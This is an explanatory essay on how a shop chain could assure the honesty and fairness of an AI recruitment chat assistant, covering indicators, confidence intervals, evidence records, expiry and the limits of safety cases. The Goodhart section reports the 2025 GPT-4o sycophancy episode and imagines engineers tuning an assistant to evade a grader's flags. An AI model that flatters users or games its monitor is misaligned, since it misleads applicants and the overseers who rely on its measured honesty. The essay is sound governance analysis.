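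Under the chain's honesty requirement, the chat may contradict the vacancy record in at most 1% of answers. Reviewers found contradictions in 3% of answers, with an interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. The whole interval is above the threshold, so the chain cannot claim that it met the requirement. The chain also promises that a recruiter reviews every application. The threshold for unreviewed applications is zero, so one unreviewed rejection refutes a claim that the chain kept this promise.

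Other claims allow for some failures. Koopman and Kane give the example of one incident per 100 million kilometres. If a fleet's true rate is exactly this, it will have at least one incident in 100 million kilometres about 63% of the time, but four or more only about 2% of the time. One incident therefore does not prove the claim false, but four would be strong evidence against it.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that a claim can be false even while its indicator stays within the threshold, because an indicator catches only some of the ways the claim can fail. UL 4600 therefore requires companies to supplement lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, with leading indicators, which warn of it beforehand. For the chain, a leading indicator could be the number of shops whose managers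 have not confirmed the shop's wages in the past month, and a lagging one the number of applicants who received a wrong wage figure.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that test whether the other indicators work. One raises an alarm when a serious loss occurs even though no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. If an applicant proves that the chat misled her in a month when every other figure looked fine, the chain should correct her case and find out why its indicators gave no warning.

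### A template for one evidence record

Rao and colleagues describe the best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring AI as being at an early stage, so there is no settled format for the chain. The record below contains what a reader would need to dispute one claim. It covers answers that are literally true but misleading, and uses the March estimate of 0.25%.

| Field | Entry |
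|---|---|
| Claim | In March, fewer than 0.5% of the chat's answers misled applicants |
| Requirement | The chat must not use true statements to give a false impression of pay, shifts, location or contract length |
| Indicator | Share of answers that reviewers would label misleading (a separate record covers false answers) |
| Population | All 20,000 chat answers to applicants |
| Period | 1 to 31 March |
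| System version | Assistant 3.2, with the hashes of its model, instructions and settings |
| Method | An AI grader read every answer and flagged 240; human labels for 1,100 answers supplied its error rates |
| Corrected estimate | 0.25%, or about 50 answers; 95% interval from 0 to about 1.0% |
| Threshold, and who set it | 0.5%; the head of recruitment, on 20 February, after talking to ten recent applicants |
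| Result | Undecided, because the interval includes the threshold |
| Known gaps | The grader's accuracy in languages other than English; what recruiters say on the phone |
| Expires | When the provider changes the model, instructions or settings, when the chain changes the requirement, or on 30 June |

A dashboard that showed only 0.25% and 0.5% would have displayed a pass. With the interval included, the evidence supports only the claim that the rate was probably no higher than about 1%. If people checked the flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the others, the upper limit could fall just below 0.5%, but a single misleading answer among the 1,000 would raise it to about 0.7%.

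The record includes names and dates so that readers can check who chose the threshold and whether they chose it before seeing the results. If the head of recruitment had chosen it in April, after seeing the interval, she could have picked 1.1% and declared success.

### When evidence expires

If the provider replaces version 3.2 with 3.3 on 15 April, the March record is weak evidence of what applicants will read in May, because the assistant's error rate and the grader's may both have changed. UL 4600 requires companies to link indicator data to the configuration that produced them and to consider whether a software update calls for new indicators.

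Some records can remain valid after an update. For example, the check that a review came before each rejection depends on the software that sends the emails, so it may still hold after a change to the language model. The chain has to include a list of the components each record depends on, so that readers can tell which records are still valid.

Renewing the evidence can take a lot of work. To show that version 3.3 misleads in fewer than 0.5% of answers, people would have to read about 600 random answers without finding a misleading one. If its true rate was 0.25%, the same as the old estimate, they would have only a 22% chance of finding none. An acceptable update would therefore usually fail this test, and people would have to read a larger sample. A provider that releases a new version every week might never have current evidence for a strict threshold.

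Evidence can also go out of date while the software stays the same. Burr and Leslie describe model drift, where a model performs worse because the world no longer resembles its training data. Something similar could happen if the chain opened shops in a new country and applicants there asked about contracts that the March sample did not cover.

Feakins and colleagues argue that people who write safety cases for advanced AI concentrate too much on the moment of deployment. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They want a safety case to cover the system from design to retirement. This would help the chain handle model updates. If separate software stops the chat from quoting any wage that a manager hasn't recently confirmed, that protection doesn't depend on which model writes the answers,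 and the chain can retest it in an afternoon.

### The moral choices in a threshold

At a threshold of 0.5%, the chain accepts up to 100 misleading answers a month. The data can show how many there were, and perhaps how many people turned down other jobs because of them, but not how many are tolerable.

The chain could require the assistant to mislead applicants no more often than its recruiters do on the phone. That treats the recruiters' conduct as good enough, so it is not a neutral standard. Another approach comes from safety engineering, where companies reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". If an hour of each manager's time would prevent half of the misleading answers, the chain could hardly call the present rate unavoidable. Burr and Leslie think it is unclear whether this principle transfers to ethical goals. Someone would also still have to decide how much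 time managers should spend to keep an applicant from being misled.

Deciding who bears the burden of proof is also a moral choice. The March interval, which runs from 0 to 1.0%, is too wide to show whether the chain met the threshold. Whichever side has to prove its case will therefore fail, so the record should specify whether the chain has to prove that it met the threshold or its critics have to prove that it did not. The chain chose the software and controls the evidence, which is a good reason to put the burden on the chain.

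### Two systems with the same score

Managers comparing products often want a single ethics score. Some argue that nobody can benchmark ethics at all, but the next table illustrates a more practical objection. Each invented assistant gets up to 100 points on each of four measures, and its score is the average.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers that match the vacancy record | 96 | 99 |
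| Questions answered when the record contains the answer | 84 | 99 |
| Women's impact ratio, times 100 | 90 | 62 |
| Rejections that followed a recruiter's review | 90 | 100 |
| Average | 90 | 90 |

A and B have the same score but fail different people. At 4,000 rejections a month, A sends 400 without a review. B reviews every case but shortlists women at less than two-thirds of the rate for men. The ranking also depends on the weights, so a provider that chooses them can choose which system ranks higher. A scores higher, 90 to 84.4, if the impact ratio counts double, and B scores higher, 92 to 90, if reviews count double.

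An average also lets a company offset discrimination with quick, accurate answers about shift patterns, which don't help the women who missed the shortlist. The chain would do better to set a minimum for each measure. If it required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and a review before every rejection, both assistants would fail.

### When one violation is enough

A low rate of violations does not settle what a company owes to an individual, just as 30 years of careful driving does not excuse a driver who runs a red light and injures somebody. If a company's AI assistant rejects one applicant in 4,000 because of her ethnicity, she has suffered discrimination, even though the company might reasonably be proud of a rate of 0.025%.

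The same issue comes up with self-driving cars, whose makers often argue that their vehicles cause fewer crashes than people do. *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2024) lists requirements that a lower crash total does not satisfy, including avoiding unequal risks and negligent driving. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a reduction in net statistical harm only the starting point. A fleet could halve deaths and still be unacceptable if most of the remaining victims were wheelchair users whom its cameras failed to recognise.

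Every method of hiring makes mistakes, so a rule against any violation would forbid human recruiters as well. If the assistant discriminates far less often than recruiters did, giving it up could harm more people. That is a reason to use the assistant, but it doesn't show that the chain owes nothing to the person it wronged.

The chain therefore needs two claims, one about the rate and another such as "Everyone we know we misled received a correction within five working days." If reviewers confirm 40 misleading answers among the grader's flags in March, and the chain contacts only 31 of the applicants who received them, the second claim is false even if the rate is well below its threshold.

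### When the measure becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. If the provider's bonus depends on how few answers the grader flags, its engineers will be tempted to tune the assistant to avoid flags. The flags could then fall by half while just as many applicants are misled about the pay.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT (Willison, 2025). The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. One of the changes was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up is a reasonable sign that an answer was helpful, but people also like answers that agree with them. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal,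 which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests before it released the GPT‑4o update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward based on user ratings, it mostly measured whether users were pleased. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that OpenAI withdrew the update. The ratings were probably not the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including some to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused it in combination.

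The chain can protect itself by withholding some measurements from the provider, such as a random sample that people read and that affects nobody's bonus. UL 4600 similarly recommends regularly comparing what the leading indicators predicted with the harm that later occurred. If the grader raises fewer and fewer flags over three months, but new recruits complain as often as before that the pay is not what they expected, the flags have probably stopped measuring honesty.

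People also tend to measure what is easy. The chain's software can record response times without extra work, but somebody has to ask applicants what they understood. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) describes a related problem in written records. Software can fill in many technical details automatically, while people have to write down why they made a decision. If they are short of time, the reasons go out of date first, though investigators often need those most.

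### Does documentation change what people do?

Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 publications with evidence about how such documents work in practice. They found little direct evidence that documentation leads to better governance. In one experiment they describe, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, but those without it often recognised similar concerns when the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan.

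The records are often poor. Practitioners told researchers that documentation counted for little in promotions, so they rushed it, left questions blank or copied text from other systems' documents. Fewer than 30% of public model cards contained any evaluation results. In one study, however, people in Wikipedia communities used a documentation toolkit to discuss trade-offs and made better-informed decisions about the design and use of AI. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for their relevance and did not try to collect all of them, so their review is better at identifying problems than at establishing how common they are.

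Critics who say that assurance arguments mostly produce paperwork can point to the Nimrod aircraft that the Royal Air Force lost in Afghanistan in 2006. An independent review in 2009 called the plane's safety case, drawn up by BAE Systems, "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had missed the key dangers, and writing it had become a "tick-box" exercise. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible. Somebody whose job is to argue that a system is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

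*Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, the Alan Turing Institute and University of York's description of a free tool for building and sharing ethical arguments, acknowledges that the process may take significant time and organisational capacity. A small employer might spend its whole budget on the argument and have no money left to fix the chat.

Burr and Leslie reply that putting claims in an assurance argument opens them to refutation. A critic could use the record to test the claim "Fewer than 0.5% of answers misled applicants in March", whereas an applicant could not show that "We take honesty seriously" is false. They accept that a company could use such an argument as cover for bad conduct, but they expect gaps to be easier to see when the argument is explicit.

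The Nimrod case supports only part of this reply. The written safety case let the reviewers identify what its writers had missed, but only after the aircraft was lost. In practice, an argument is open to refutation only if someone with a reason to refute it can see it in time. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, similarly conclude that internal company documents are necessary but insufficient. They want documents that outsiders can audit, and regulators with the power to act on the findings.

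The chain could give a trade union the March record and let it pick 100 answers at random, which people who have recently looked for work would then reread. If they judged three misleading, the 95% interval for the share of misleading answers would run from about 1% to 8.5%, and the chain would have to withdraw its claim or defend its reviewers' idea of what misleads an applicant.
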